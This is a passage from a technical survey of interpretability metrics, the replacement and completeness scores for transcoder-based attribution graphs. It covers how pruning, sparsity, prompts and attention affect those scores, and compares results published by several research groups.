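$$R = \frac{\sum_{\text{embeddings}} w_s}{\sum_{\text{embeddings}} w_s + \sum_{\text{errors}} w_s}.$$

Error nodes have no inputs, so a path can start at an error node but can't pass through one. Every path to the output therefore starts either at a token or at an error node, and the two sums in the denominator add up to 1. In the example, $R$ is 0.576.

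The completeness score looks at each node's immediate inputs. Write $\varepsilon_t$ for the share of node $t$'s input that comes directly from error nodes. Then

$$C = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,(1 - \varepsilon_t)}{\sum_t w_t},$$

where both sums run over the nodes that have inputs, which are the features and the logits. A logit has no outgoing edges and so no entry for influence on itself. Its weight is its probability, as in the pseudocode that Ameisen and colleagues publish for pruning edges. The example gives weights of 1 for the logit, 0.6 for F2 and 0.72 for F1, and their non-error shares are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8. So $C$ is (0.9 + 0.42 + 0.576) / 2.32 = 1.896 / 2.32, or about 0.82.

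The same small graph has a replacement score of 0.58 and a completeness score of 0.82. Ameisen and colleagues describe completeness as giving more "partial credit", while the replacement score rewards complete explanations. Both scores can be understood through random walks that start at the logit and step back from each node to one of its inputs, chosen with probability equal to its share, until they reach the embedding or an error node. In this graph, 1,000 walks would take about 2,320 steps, and about 576 walks would end at the embedding and 424 at an error node. The replacement score is the fraction of walks that end at the embedding, 576 out of 1,000. Completeness is the fraction of steps that avoid an error node, 1,896 out of 2,320. A walk that hits an error node on its third step counts as a failure in the replacement score but still adds two successes to completeness.

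An exact relation between the scores follows from this. Each failed walk contains exactly one step onto an error node, so

$$1 - R = (1 - C)\,L,$$

where $L$ is the average number of edges in a path, whether it starts at a token or at an error node. In the example, 0.424 = 0.183 × 2.32. Every path has at least one edge, so the replacement score can never be higher than completeness, and the gap between them grows with the length of the paths. A graph with 90% completeness has a replacement score of 0.8 if its paths average two edges and 0.5 if they average five.

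Embeddings and error nodes have no inputs to scale, so they need their own convention. The published pseudocode divides a row that sums to zero by a tiny constant, which leaves the row at zero. This doesn't change the replacement score, but it could affect completeness. A program that computed one minus the error share for every row would give a perfect 1 to each node without inputs, including error nodes. If it then averaged over all nodes, the example's completeness would be 2.896 / 3.32, or 0.87 instead of 0.82. The definition in terms of input edges excludes such nodes. Anyone comparing completeness scores from two implementations should check that both exclude them.

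Both scores also depend only on the amount of error, not on where in the prompt it arises. Suppose 70% of the influence on a refusal came from the standard chat formatting, which is the same in every conversation, and 30% came from error nodes on the words of the request. The replacement score would be 0.70, which looks fairly good, but the graph would leave out everything that distinguished the request from a harmless one.

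### The first published scores

Ameisen and colleagues report two scores for each of two kinds of transcoder, both with 10 million features and trained on the 18-layer model. They also report average path lengths for both kinds, measured on a different prompt.

| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement | Average path length (different prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 |
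| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 |

The scores in the table, 0.61 and 0.37, are best read as results for one prompt, not as averages over a test set. They appear beside links to two graphs for "Examiner interviews are available via", which "telephone" completes. Ameisen and colleagues also built a test set of 260 short passages, a size they chose because graphs take a lot of computation, but they show the average scores only in a plot. The prompt in the table comes from a separate list that they wrote to exercise basic abilities. They call its graphs representative, so the averages may be similar. The linked graphs are also pruned, and it isn't clear whether the scores beside them were computed before or after pruning.

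In the table, the two kinds of transcoder differ by only two points in completeness but by 24 in replacement. At a typical node, the cross-layer graph has only slightly less error than the per-layer one. The replacement gap is probably larger because per-layer graphs have longer paths, and each extra link is another chance to reach an error node.

A rough calculation supports this. If every link had the same chance of avoiding error, equal to the completeness score, and every path had the average length, the replacement score would be completeness raised to the power of the path length. That gives about 0.60 (0.80^2.3) for the cross-layer transcoder and about 0.40 (0.78^3.7) for the per-layer one, close to the published scores of 0.61 and 0.37. With a path length of 2.3, the per-layer figure would be about 0.56, so the longer chains would account for most of the difference. The close match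 is partly luck, because the calculation combines scores from the telephone prompt with path lengths from an analogy about capitals, and real links are not all equally reliable.

Using the exact relation between the scores avoids mixing prompts. It implies that paths in the telephone graphs averaged (1 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.80), or about 1.95 edges, with the cross-layer transcoder and about 2.9 with the per-layer one. These averages include paths cut short because they start at error nodes, so it makes sense that they are lower than 2.3 and 3.7. With its own completeness but paths as short as the cross-layer graph's, the per-layer graph would have had a replacement score of about 0.57. On this estimate, path length accounts for about 20 points of the 24-point gap in replacement score, and completeness accounts for the rest.

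The relation also suggests that Ameisen and colleagues left nodes without inputs out of the average. If they had counted those nodes as fully explained, the cross-layer scores would imply an average path of about 0.95 edges, and no path can have fewer than one. Rounding could barely account for the difference, and only if almost every path in the graph were a single edge.

So a higher replacement score does not necessarily mean better features. A cross-layer transcoder can represent seven successive Copenhagen features as features in the first layer alone, which leaves fewer links that can break. At 78% per link, a chain of seven would stay intact only about 18% of the time. Neither score measures mechanistic faithfulness, which here means whether the shorter path accurately describes the model's steps.

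Ameisen and colleagues report that, on the 260 passages, switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores more than any other change to the method. Adding features also helped a great deal, with diminishing returns. They used the scores to track improvements in their dictionaries and to flag prompts on which the method did badly, and they don't regard them as quantities to optimise for their own sake. The scores suit these modest uses well because comparing results on the same prompts with the same type of transcoder avoids most of the problems above.

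### Pruning

Analysts read a pruned version of the graph. The pruning algorithm ranks nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the top ones until they account for a chosen share of the total, 80% by default. It then scores each remaining edge by multiplying the edge's share of its target's input by the target's influence, and keeps the strongest edges until they account for 98% of the total. The package page for *circuit-tracer*, by Hanna and colleagues, lists the same two defaults. Ameisen and colleagues found that pruning with these settings typically reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. They say the thresholds are arbitrary and that they picked them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read.

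Ameisen and colleagues describe the 80% as the share of the output that the pruned graph explains, but only "very roughly speaking". The description is rough partly because the ranking adds up influence over all nodes, so a path through three nodes is counted three times. In the small example, the influences of the embedding, the features and the error add up to 2.32, although the output has only one unit of influence to explain.

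They therefore use the two scores to measure how much pruning degrades the graph, and count every removed node as error. Without that rule, pruning could make a graph look better. Suppose an analyst deletes F2 from the example. If the logit's remaining inputs are rescaled to sum to one, F1 supplies 75% and error 25%, and the replacement score rises from 0.576 to 0.6, even though the graph has lost an important feature. If F2 counts as error instead, the replacement score falls to 0.24 and completeness to about 0.42.

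Ameisen and colleagues show the effect on a real graph, for another invented acronym, at four settings of the node threshold.

| Share of influence kept | Completeness | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.87 | 236 |
| 90% | 0.83 | 137 |
| 80% (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 27 |

Early cuts lower completeness much less per node than later ones. Going from 236 nodes to 55 removes about three-quarters of the graph and lowers completeness by 17 points, or about one point for every 11 nodes. Going from 55 to 27 lowers it by another 12 points, or about one for every two nodes. The default is near the point where completeness starts to fall faster, so it is a sensible choice even though nobody derived it from a principle.

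The table also shows that a completeness score means little without its pruning threshold. The same prompt, model and transcoder give scores from 0.58 to 0.87, depending on how much of the graph the analyst wants to read. A score of 0.70 reflects both what the transcoder failed to reconstruct and what the analyst discarded, and only the unpruned score can separate the two. The replacement scores for these graphs can be no higher than their completeness scores and are probably much lower. If paths in the default graph averaged two edges, for example, a completeness score of 0.70 would mean a replacement score of 0.40.

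Long prompts are a further complication because the number of active features grows with the number of tokens. Ameisen and colleagues can build the graph outwards from the output instead of computing all of it and discarding most. At each step they compute the inputs of the nodes that currently seem most influential, and they stop at a set number of nodes. While building the graph, they count unexplored nodes as error. *circuit-tracer* has a default limit of 7,500 feature nodes, which a prompt with 100 active features per token would reach after 75 tokens.

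The simplified diagrams that most readers see have no score. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the output these diagrams account for, because they often leave out "boring" but necessary parts, such as features in an arithmetic prompt that indicate a maths problem. Leaving these parts out is reasonable, since a diagram that included everything would be unreadable. However, a score quoted near a diagram applies to the much larger graph from which the diagram was simplified.

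### What absolute values hide

Taking absolute values ignores whether an input raises or lowers a node's activation. Suppose a feature receives +10 from one feature, −9 from another and +1 from an error node. Its net input is 2, and the error supplies half of that. By absolute value, the error's share is 1 out of 20, or 5%, so the node looks 95% explained. Absolute values can also overstate the error's share. If two error nodes contribute +5 and −5 and a feature contributes +2, the errors cancel and the feature accounts for the whole net input, but the error share is 10 out of 12, or 83%.

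Keeping the signs would cause worse problems. In the first case, the signed shares would be 500%, −450% and 50%, and if the inputs cancelled exactly, the shares would be undefined. Multiplying such shares along a path would not give a useful measure of how much a graph explains. Ameisen and colleagues mention the option of setting negative weights to zero before scaling, but their pseudocode uses absolute values. The choice affects the Texas feature, whose only error input is negative. Its error share is 9% with absolute values and zero if negative weights are dropped.

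Large negative inputs occur in practice. The strongest listed input to the "say DAG" feature is negative and comes from a feature for the letter "n" at the start of a word. It is more than twice as strong as the largest positive input. With absolute values, the "n" feature ranks as the largest contributor to "say DAG", even though it suppresses that feature. Dropping negative weights would remove it from the calculation, along with any explanation of the suppression that the other inputs had to outweigh.

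Whole paths can also cancel each other. A feature may raise the output's logit along one path and lower it by the same amount along another, so its net effect in the graph is zero. Both paths still add to its influence, so pruning will keep the feature and the scores will give its inputs a large weight, even though removing it might hardly change the answer.

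## How the scores change with transcoder, model and prompts

Ameisen and colleagues published a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness of 0.80 for one transcoder, one model and apparently one prompt. Other groups have since reported replacement scores from 0.30 to about 0.8. A higher score could come from a better transcoder, but also from an easier prompt, a smaller model, more active features or a different pruning rule.

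### The joint study of August 2025

The joint study by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire, Decode and Google DeepMind comes closest to changing only the transcoder. They trained many transcoder designs on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model from 2019, for 100 million tokens each, and computed replacement scores from unpruned graphs on 260 curated prompts. GPT-2 produces an unusually large vector at the first position, which distorted the scores, so they added an extra token to the start of every prompt and left it out of the attribution. They repeated the main comparisons on Meta's Llama 3.2 1B in an appendix.

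CLTs generally scored higher than PLTs, even when both had roughly the same number of parameters, though the difference was then not dramatic. To match the parameter counts, Lindsey and colleagues gave the PLTs 131,072 features per layer and the CLTs 32,768, because a CLT for 12 layers has 78 decoder matrices and the PLTs have 12.

This helps interpret the larger gap that Ameisen and colleagues found, 0.61 for the CLT against 0.37 for the PLT. Their two transcoders had the same number of features, so the CLT had about five times as many parameters, which may account for some of its lead. Depth may also matter, because an 18-layer model allows longer chains than a 12-layer one, and long chains lower a PLT's replacement score.

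The activation function made less difference. JumpReLU did best for CLTs, but ReLU and TopK, which keeps only the *K* most active features, did nearly as well.

### Where the measures part ways

Lindsey and colleagues found that reconstruction error and replacement score were highly correlated for any one transcoder design, but two changes to the transcoders broke this correlation.

One was a skip connection, which adds a linear map from the transcoder's input straight to its output:

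$$TC_{skip}(x) = W_{dec}\,z(x) + b_{dec} + W_{skip}\,x.$$

The last term has no sparsity penalty. It can model the linear part of the MLP's behaviour, leaving the rest to the features. It might also give a PLT some of a CLT's advantages with little extra compute, because an early feature's output can pass through the skip connections of later layers. On GPT-2, skip PLTs had lower reconstruction error than ordinary PLTs at the same L0, but their replacement scores were generally lower, except when very few features were active.

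Lindsey and colleagues believe that skip connections pass on errors from earlier layers. The input $x$ contains those errors, and $W_{skip}$ carries them into the output. Suppose the skip term supplies 10 units of a layer's output, 4 of which come from an earlier error. All 10 units count as explained when reconstruction error is measured. In the graph, 4 of them trace back to an error node, so only 6 count toward the replacement score.

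On Llama, skip transcoders also had a worse replacement score at any given reconstruction error, but they reduced the error enough to score better overall. The finding that skip connections don't help therefore applies to GPT-2 and may not hold for larger models.

The other change was end-to-end fine-tuning, which Ameisen and colleagues had suggested. Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned a skip PLT for GPT-2 on a mixture of reconstruction error and the KL divergence between the replacement model's predictions and the original's. The divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20 and the unexplained variance barely changed (0.226 to 0.23), but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705. They suggest that giving reconstruction more weight or using a different end-to-end objective might work better, but they did not pursue this.

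Another likely reason is that KL divergence describes the replacement model, while the replacement score describes the local replacement model. If the fine-tuned transcoders learned to cancel one another's errors, as those of Bushnaq and colleagues did, the replacement model's predictions would improve, but the replacement score would still count each error in full.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) makes the same distinction. It groups the replacement score, despite its name, with reconstruction error as a measure of how well a transcoder approximates the MLPs. It puts KL divergence and top-1 agreement in a separate group, as measures of how well the whole replacement model imitates the original.

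Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) report in *CLT-Forge*, which describes an open-source library for training CLTs, that training on the replacement score itself gave unstable, noisy results. They still train on reconstruction error as a proxy for the score.

### Score against sparsity

More active features (a higher L0) usually mean less error and therefore higher scores, so a score should be reported with its L0, just as a reconstruction error should.

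*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) uses 100 prompts to compare transcoders with different rules for choosing which features stay active. Of the four tested, the JumpReLU transcoder had the worst reconstruction error but the second-best replacement score. It also had the highest L0, with 452 active features per token against 360 or fewer for the others, and the paper attributes its high score to the additional paths these features provide. Without the L0 figures, it would look as if JumpReLU had found better features.

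Researchers can get a sparse graph by training a sparse transcoder or by pruning the graph afterwards. Lindsey and colleagues trained CLTs at several L0 values and pruned their graphs by different amounts. For a given final sparsity, graphs scored lower with no pruning or very heavy pruning than with a moderate amount. They recommend training with about 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph should have. For a graph with 20 features per token, that means training at an L0 of about 100 to 200.

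This is probably because training and pruning discard different things. During training, the sparsity penalty limits how many features fire on a token, regardless of what an analyst will later ask. Pruning starts from a particular output and can drop features that are active but irrelevant to it. Ameisen and colleagues' default settings, which cut the number of nodes about tenfold, are at the upper end of the recommended range.

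The scores also depend on how removed features are counted, so two programs could prune the same nodes from the same graph and report very different scores. When Lindsey and colleagues remove a feature, they add its contribution to the error node at the same layer and position before taking absolute values. Suppose a node receives +3 from a feature that stays, +2 from one that they remove, and −1.5 from the error node. Merging the last two gives an error share of 0.5 out of 3.5, or 14%. Counting them as separate errors would give 3.5 out of 6.5, or 54%.

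### Newer transcoders and larger models

Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for CLTs on both GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. These are well above Ameisen and colleagues' 0.61 and 0.80, even though the newer transcoders reconstruct the MLP outputs less accurately. They leave about 25% of the variance unexplained, whereas the earlier transcoder had an error of 11.5%. Part of that difference comes from dividing the newer error by variance instead of average squared size, but better reconstruction clearly doesn't explain the higher scores.

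The models are smaller than most that people want to explain, and the prompts may be easier. Draye and colleagues don't say which prompts they used for the headline scores or whether they pruned the graphs. The one graph they show, for the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', has a replacement score of 0.77. Their L0 figures, 10 for GPT-2 and 22.5 for Llama, are also hard to compare with others because the paper doesn't specify whether they are totals across layers or averages per layer. The GPT-2 figure could mean either 10 or 120 active features per token.

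The relationship between the two scores also differs between papers. Dividing one minus the replacement score by one minus the completeness score gives the average path length, which was about 1.95 edges for Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer graph. The same calculation gives about 4 for Draye and colleagues, although rounding could put it anywhere from about 3 to 5.5. It gives 3.9 for the best transcoder in *Cross-Layer TopK*, which scored 0.617 for replacement and 0.902 for completeness. These graphs may really have longer paths, or the programs may have counted tokens and error nodes as fully explained when averaging completeness. In the second case, the division gives the path length plus one, so the true averages would be about 3. We can't determine which explanation is right from the published scores, so replacement is the safer score to compare between papers.

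*Cross-Layer TopK* also compares two ways of choosing active features. Its proposed method chooses them across all layers together, so some layers can use more than others. With 360 active features per token, this method scored 0.04 higher on replacement and 0.008 higher on completeness than choosing features layer by layer. Because the prompts and the L0 were the same, this is better evidence of progress than a much larger gap between scores from two papers.

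*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's newest open transcoders, which cover larger models. There are per-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, but CLTs only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion. The evaluation covers reconstruction error and the rise in the model's loss, but not replacement or completeness scores.

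McDougall and colleagues plot how many features it takes to account for a given share of influence, for one prompt about an invented "National Data Authority". CLTs needed fewer features than PLTs, and skip connections reduced the number for both. The plot measures how concentrated the influence is, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the GPT-2 result on skip connections. A graph can concentrate its influence in a few features and still have a large share coming from error nodes.

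Scores for larger models are harder to find. Hanna and Ameisen tested their circuits in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters by intervening on features. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, traced how Gemma 3 4B handles images and say that the human effort required makes quantitative evaluation difficult. Image prompts would also be hard to score. Each image becomes 256 tokens, and 48 features fire per token in each of 34 layers, or about 418,000 active features. Yang and colleagues limit the graph to 7,500, less than 2% of them, so a score would depend heavily on whether the program treated the rest as error or ignored them.

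Prompt length affects scores even without such a limit. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) scored unpruned graphs for 300 conversations with Qwen-2.5-7B, 100 each of two, four and six turns. Both scores rose with the number of turns for all three kinds of sparse autoencoder they tried. They suggest that longer conversations may spread the computation over more features, but did not test this. Their graphs use autoencoders at only four layers and combine all the tokens in a turn, so the effect may differ in ordinary graphs. Still, a group's average score could rise after it moved to longer prompts, even if its features had not improved.

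### Neuronpedia's subgraph scores

Neuronpedia, a website for building and sharing attribution graphs, uses the names "replacement" and "completeness" for a second pair of scores. These apply to a subgraph, the set of features a user has selected from the full graph and usually sorted into supernodes. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, define subgraph replacement as the share of influence from tokens to output that flows through the selected features. Subgraph completeness is the share of the selected nodes' inputs that comes from selected features, weighted by influence.

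In a full graph, only what the transcoder failed to reconstruct counts as unexplained. Scoring a subgraph also counts every feature the user left out, even if that feature is interpretable. Two people who keep different features can therefore get different scores from the same graph.

Birardi and Paulo show how much scores can differ between subgraphs for the same prompt, using Gemma-2-2B and the Dallas prompt. Their automated method grouped 458 features into eight supernodes and reached a replacement score of 0.53 and a completeness score of 0.83. A handmade subgraph had only 21 features in five supernodes, and scored 0.30 for replacement and 0.70 for completeness.

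The smaller, human-made subgraph was almost as useful for changing the model's answer. Birardi and Paulo tried to make the model answer "Austin" to prompts about 49 other states by suppressing features for the original state and amplifying features for Texas. This worked for 40 states with the Texas features from their automated method and for 38 with those from the human-made subgraph. The comparison covers only the amplified features, because the suppressed ones came from the automated method both times. But it shows that a person can find most of the features that matter for an intervention and still get a low subgraph score.

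### Comparing the published scores

In the table, a dash means that the source does not give the detail with the score.

| Source | Model | Transcoder | L0 | Prompts | Pruning | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer research model | CLT, 10 million features | 88 | Apparently one | Unclear | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer research model | PLT, 10 million features | – | Apparently one | Unclear | 0.37 | 0.78 |
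| Lindsey and colleagues | GPT-2 | Skip PLT | – | – | – | 0.723 | – |
| Lindsey and colleagues | GPT-2 | Same, after fine-tuning | – | – | – | 0.705 | – |
| Draye and colleagues | GPT-2 | CLT, 24,576 features per layer | 10 | – | – | About 0.8 | About 0.95 |
| Draye and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | CLT, 65,536 features per layer | 22.5 | – | – | About 0.8 | About 0.95 |
| *Cross-Layer TopK* | – | Features chosen layer by layer | 360 | 100 | – | 0.577 | 0.894 |
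| *Cross-Layer TopK* | – | Features chosen across layers | 360 | 100 | – | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| Der and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B | Autoencoders at four layers | 128 | 300 conversations | None | Chart only | Chart only |
| Birardi and Paulo | Gemma-2-2B | CLT, about 2.5 million features | – | One | Automated subgraph, 458 features | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Birardi and Paulo | Gemma-2-2B | CLT, about 2.5 million features | – | One | Human-made subgraph, 21 features | 0.30 | 0.70 |

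Only pairs of rows from the same source support a conclusion about transcoders. Even then, the two rows from Ameisen and colleagues differ in the number of parameters, and the last two rows differ only in what someone selected.

A fair comparison of two transcoders would use the same model, prompts and L0, or better, a curve of scores over a range of L0 values. It would use scores from unpruned graphs, since pruning settings vary. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), for example, keeps edges that account for 95% of influence instead of the usual 98%. It would also use the same program, node limit and treatment of the first token for both transcoders.

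Testing both transcoders on the same prompts makes small differences in their scores easier to detect. Suppose scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.15. With two separate sets of 100 prompts, the difference in average score would have a standard error of about 0.02, so a gain of 0.04 would be only just distinguishable from chance. If both transcoders run on the same 100 prompts, most of the variation between prompts cancels out.

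Comparisons over several years are harder because the models change too. One solution is to train the old transcoder design on the new model as well. Suppose the old design scored 0.60 on the old model but scores only 0.45 on the new one, where a new design scores 0.62. The new model is harder to explain, since the old design scores 0.15 lower on it, and the new design improves the score on that model by 0.17. Comparing only the old design on the old model with the new design on the new model would show an improvement of 0.02.

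## Computation that the scores do not count

A graph can have almost no error nodes and still leave out the step that explains the answer. Error nodes represent only errors in reconstructing the MLP outputs, so the replacement and completeness scores don't account for how the model computes its attention patterns or which features it switches off.

### Attention patterns taken as given

To set its attention pattern, a head computes a query vector from the current position and a key vector from each position it could draw on. The dot product of a query and a key is the attention score for that pair of positions. The softmax function turns these scores into the pattern's weights, which are positive and sum to one. Researchers call the part of the head that computes these weights the QK (query-key) circuit, and the part that copies information between positions the OV (output-value) circuit.

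The local replacement model fixes the attention patterns, so the graph shows what heads copy between tokens but not why they attend to those tokens. Suppose a head gives an earlier token a weight of 0.9, and a feature there contributes 4.5 to a later feature through that head. With a weight of 0.1, the feature would have contributed only 0.5. But the weight enters the graph as a constant, so no node represents what caused it, and neither score counts it as unexplained.

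Ameisen and colleagues introduce the problem with an extreme case, a model with attention layers and no MLPs. A graph of such a model would need no transcoders, so it would have no error nodes. All the influence would start at the tokens, and both scores would be a perfect 1, even though the graph would not explain any attention patterns. Reconstruction error and top-1 agreement would not reveal this either, because reconstruction error covers only MLP outputs and the replacement model used to measure top-1 agreement keeps the original attention heads.

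The gap may also affect graphs that look successful. The "DAG" acronym graph attributes very little influence on the answer to the word "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by changing attention patterns, in which case the graph understates its role.

### Aunt Sally and the end of World War II

Ameisen and colleagues mostly chose case studies in which attention was not the interesting part, but they also describe two prompts where leaving attention out ruins the explanation.

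The first prompt is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". In the graph, edges run directly from "Sally" features on the earlier token to "say Sally" features and to the "Sally" logit. These edges show that the model copied the name, but not why it attended to "Sally" rather than another word. The likely reason is induction, a well-known mechanism in which an attention head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token after it. Here the current token is "Aunt", which was followed by "Sally" earlier in the prompt. Earlier methods could show this match in small models, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph is in one sense a step backwards.

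A reader who knows about induction can fill that gap by guessing. This is harder with the second prompt, a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B", and the graph attributes this mainly to a feature that fires on tokens following "(B)" and to features that promote the letter. Nothing in the graph connects 1945 with the war. It could look much the same whether the model recalled the date or defaulted to the middle option.

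Ameisen and colleagues investigated further by hand and found three features that seem to fire on the correct answer to multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features were crucial. They guessed that at the last position in the prompt, the model finds the option marked as correct and retrieves its letter, but they could not check this in the graph.

### Features that are switched off

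Attribution graphs include only features that are active on the prompt. This saves analysts from sorting through millions of inactive features, but it assumes that those features played no part in the answer.

Ameisen and colleagues give a counterexample from their work on hallucination. Haiku has "can't answer" features, which features for familiar people suppress. It answers questions about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features are off. To explain why it makes up an answer about someone unfamiliar, an analyst would need to know what kept those features off.

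Suppose the wording of a question adds 6 to the input of a "can't answer" feature whose threshold is 1. If features for Michael Jordan subtract 7, the total is −1 and the feature stays off. It has no node in the graph, so the −7 edge that explains its absence is missing too. In the acronym example, the "n" feature's negative edge into "say DAG" was visible only because "say DAG" stayed active despite it. So a graph shows suppression only when it fails to switch a feature off completely. The scores don't reflect this omission, because an inactive feature has no influence on the output.

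To find the "can't answer" features, Ameisen and colleagues compared pairs of prompts, one with a known name and one with an unknown name such as "Michael Batkin", and looked at features active in at least one prompt of each pair. A feature that is active for Batkin but not for Michael Jordan is a good candidate for a feature that Jordan's name suppresses. An analyst can add it to the Jordan graph and see which nodes inhibit it.

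This works well when the analyst already suspects which contrast matters, but attribution graphs are attractive partly because they can reveal mechanisms nobody thought to look for. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more open-ended search, in which researchers remove active features and see which inactive ones switch on. Removing one feature at a time would miss cases where another active feature is enough to keep the inactive one off. If two features each subtracted 7 in the example above, removing either would still leave the total at −1.

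Studying the transcoder's weights across all prompts is not enough either. Many of those weights connect features that never affect each other in practice. Filtering them out by keeping only pairs of features that fire together would also discard the inhibitory connections that matter here, because a feature that reliably switches another off will rarely fire at the same time as it.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

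Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended Anthropic's graphs to explain attention. Before softmax, a head's attention score is

$$s = x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k,$$

where $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual-stream vectors at the query and key positions, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Kamath and colleagues use sparse autoencoders to write each vector as a sum of features, a bias and an error. Multiplying out the two sums gives

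$$s = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, a_j\, \big(v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j\big) + \text{terms involving a bias or an error}.$$

Here $i$ runs over the features at the query position and $j$ over those at the key position, $a$ is a feature's activation and $v$ is its vector. Each term in the double sum is the amount that one pair of features adds to or subtracts from the score. If the activations are 2 and 3 and the bracket is 0.5, the pair adds 3. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) derives a similar formula and notes that the bracket depends only on trained weights, apart from an approximation for normalisation, so only the activations change from prompt to prompt.

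With 100 active features at each position, one head has 10,000 feature pairs for every two positions it could connect, and a 50-token prompt has 1,275 such combinations of positions. Kamath and colleagues handle the large number of pairs by ranking the terms by size.

A large term in a position's attention score does not necessarily explain why the head attended there, because the attention weight also depends on the other positions' scores. If two positions have scores of 5 and 3, softmax gives them weights of 88% and 12%. A pair of features that adds 2 to both scores leaves those weights unchanged. To explain the pattern, an analyst also needs to know why the other positions scored lower. Kamath and colleagues can list the terms for every position, but they have no automatic way to pick out the ones that kept the head from attending elsewhere.

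Researchers also need to know which attention heads carried each edge, because an ordinary attribution graph adds the heads' contributions together. The number of possible routes between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a path can go through any one head or bypass them all, so five layers allow 13^5, or about 371,000, routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing autoencoder features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer.

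The drawback is that effects through the MLPs, which were linear with transcoders, no longer are, so some edges may be hard to interpret or may hold only for the prompt being studied. Kamath and colleagues had also tried two methods that keep transcoder-like units or add features for the attention outputs. Those methods accumulated more error across layers, and error nodes dominated their graphs. This suggests that a completeness score that included attention would have been low, though they don't report one for any of the three methods.

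### What the extended graphs recover

For the Aunt Sally prompt, the extended graph shows that the heads carrying "Sally" forward attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues turned down the "name of aunt/uncle" features on "Sally", but only in these heads' attention computation. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic aunt names instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads, probably because later heads compensated when earlier ones stopped attending. The graph also shows that "Sally" was marked as an aunt's name because other heads had attended from the first name to the title before it.

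For the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads respond to "correct answer" features on the option they attend to. They do this in general, but more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Suppressing these features on option B and adding them to another option changed the model's choice, which supports the earlier guess.

The graph still only partly explains how the model identified 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" features seem to draw on features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but error nodes hide the inputs that come from other tokens. The unexplained step has moved from a part of the computation that the scores exclude to one that they include, so a graph that explains more could have a lower completeness score.

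A third example shows what is lost by adding heads together. Haiku correctly answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases the graph shows strong inputs from the "banana" token, but it doesn't make clear why they lead to different answers. The answers differ because one set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits and another does so when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No".

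An explanation of what a head does on one prompt may not hold on others. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) re-examined the multiple-choice head on a broad range of text and found no multiple-choice questions among its strongest examples. Their best guess is that the head retrieves whatever content the model has marked as relevant, but they aren't fully convinced this is a single behaviour. They also studied a head that connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The feature pairs for individual years made sense, but only testing many years showed that the head attends strongly for 1000 to 1986 and not for later years.

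### Replacing attention or making it sparser

Some newer methods explain attention without a dictionary of features. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) looks for small sets of directions in which queries and keys match, and attributes attention scores to them. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses one run of the original model to find the signals that cause a head to attend to a token. This method has no replacement model, so the usual graph scores don't apply.

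*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduced low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), the closest counterpart to a transcoder for attention. Lorsa replaces an attention layer with many more heads that are simpler. Each head writes in a single direction, and only a few are active on each token. In February 2026, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University combined Lorsa with transcoders in Complete Replacement Models, according to the team's *Llamascopium*.

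In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that anyone could draw these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B on Neuronpedia. This improved access. Eight months earlier, Lindsey and colleagues had noted that nobody had yet reproduced the attention extension on an open model.

A substantial fraction of Lorsa's parameters can end up unused, although *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that starting the new heads in the directions used by the original ones sharply reduces this. A deeper problem, raised by Luger and colleagues, is that some behaviours of a head need several output directions, and Lorsa splits them across many units. Its query-key side also remains complicated. They think nobody yet knows how to do for attention what transcoders do for MLPs.

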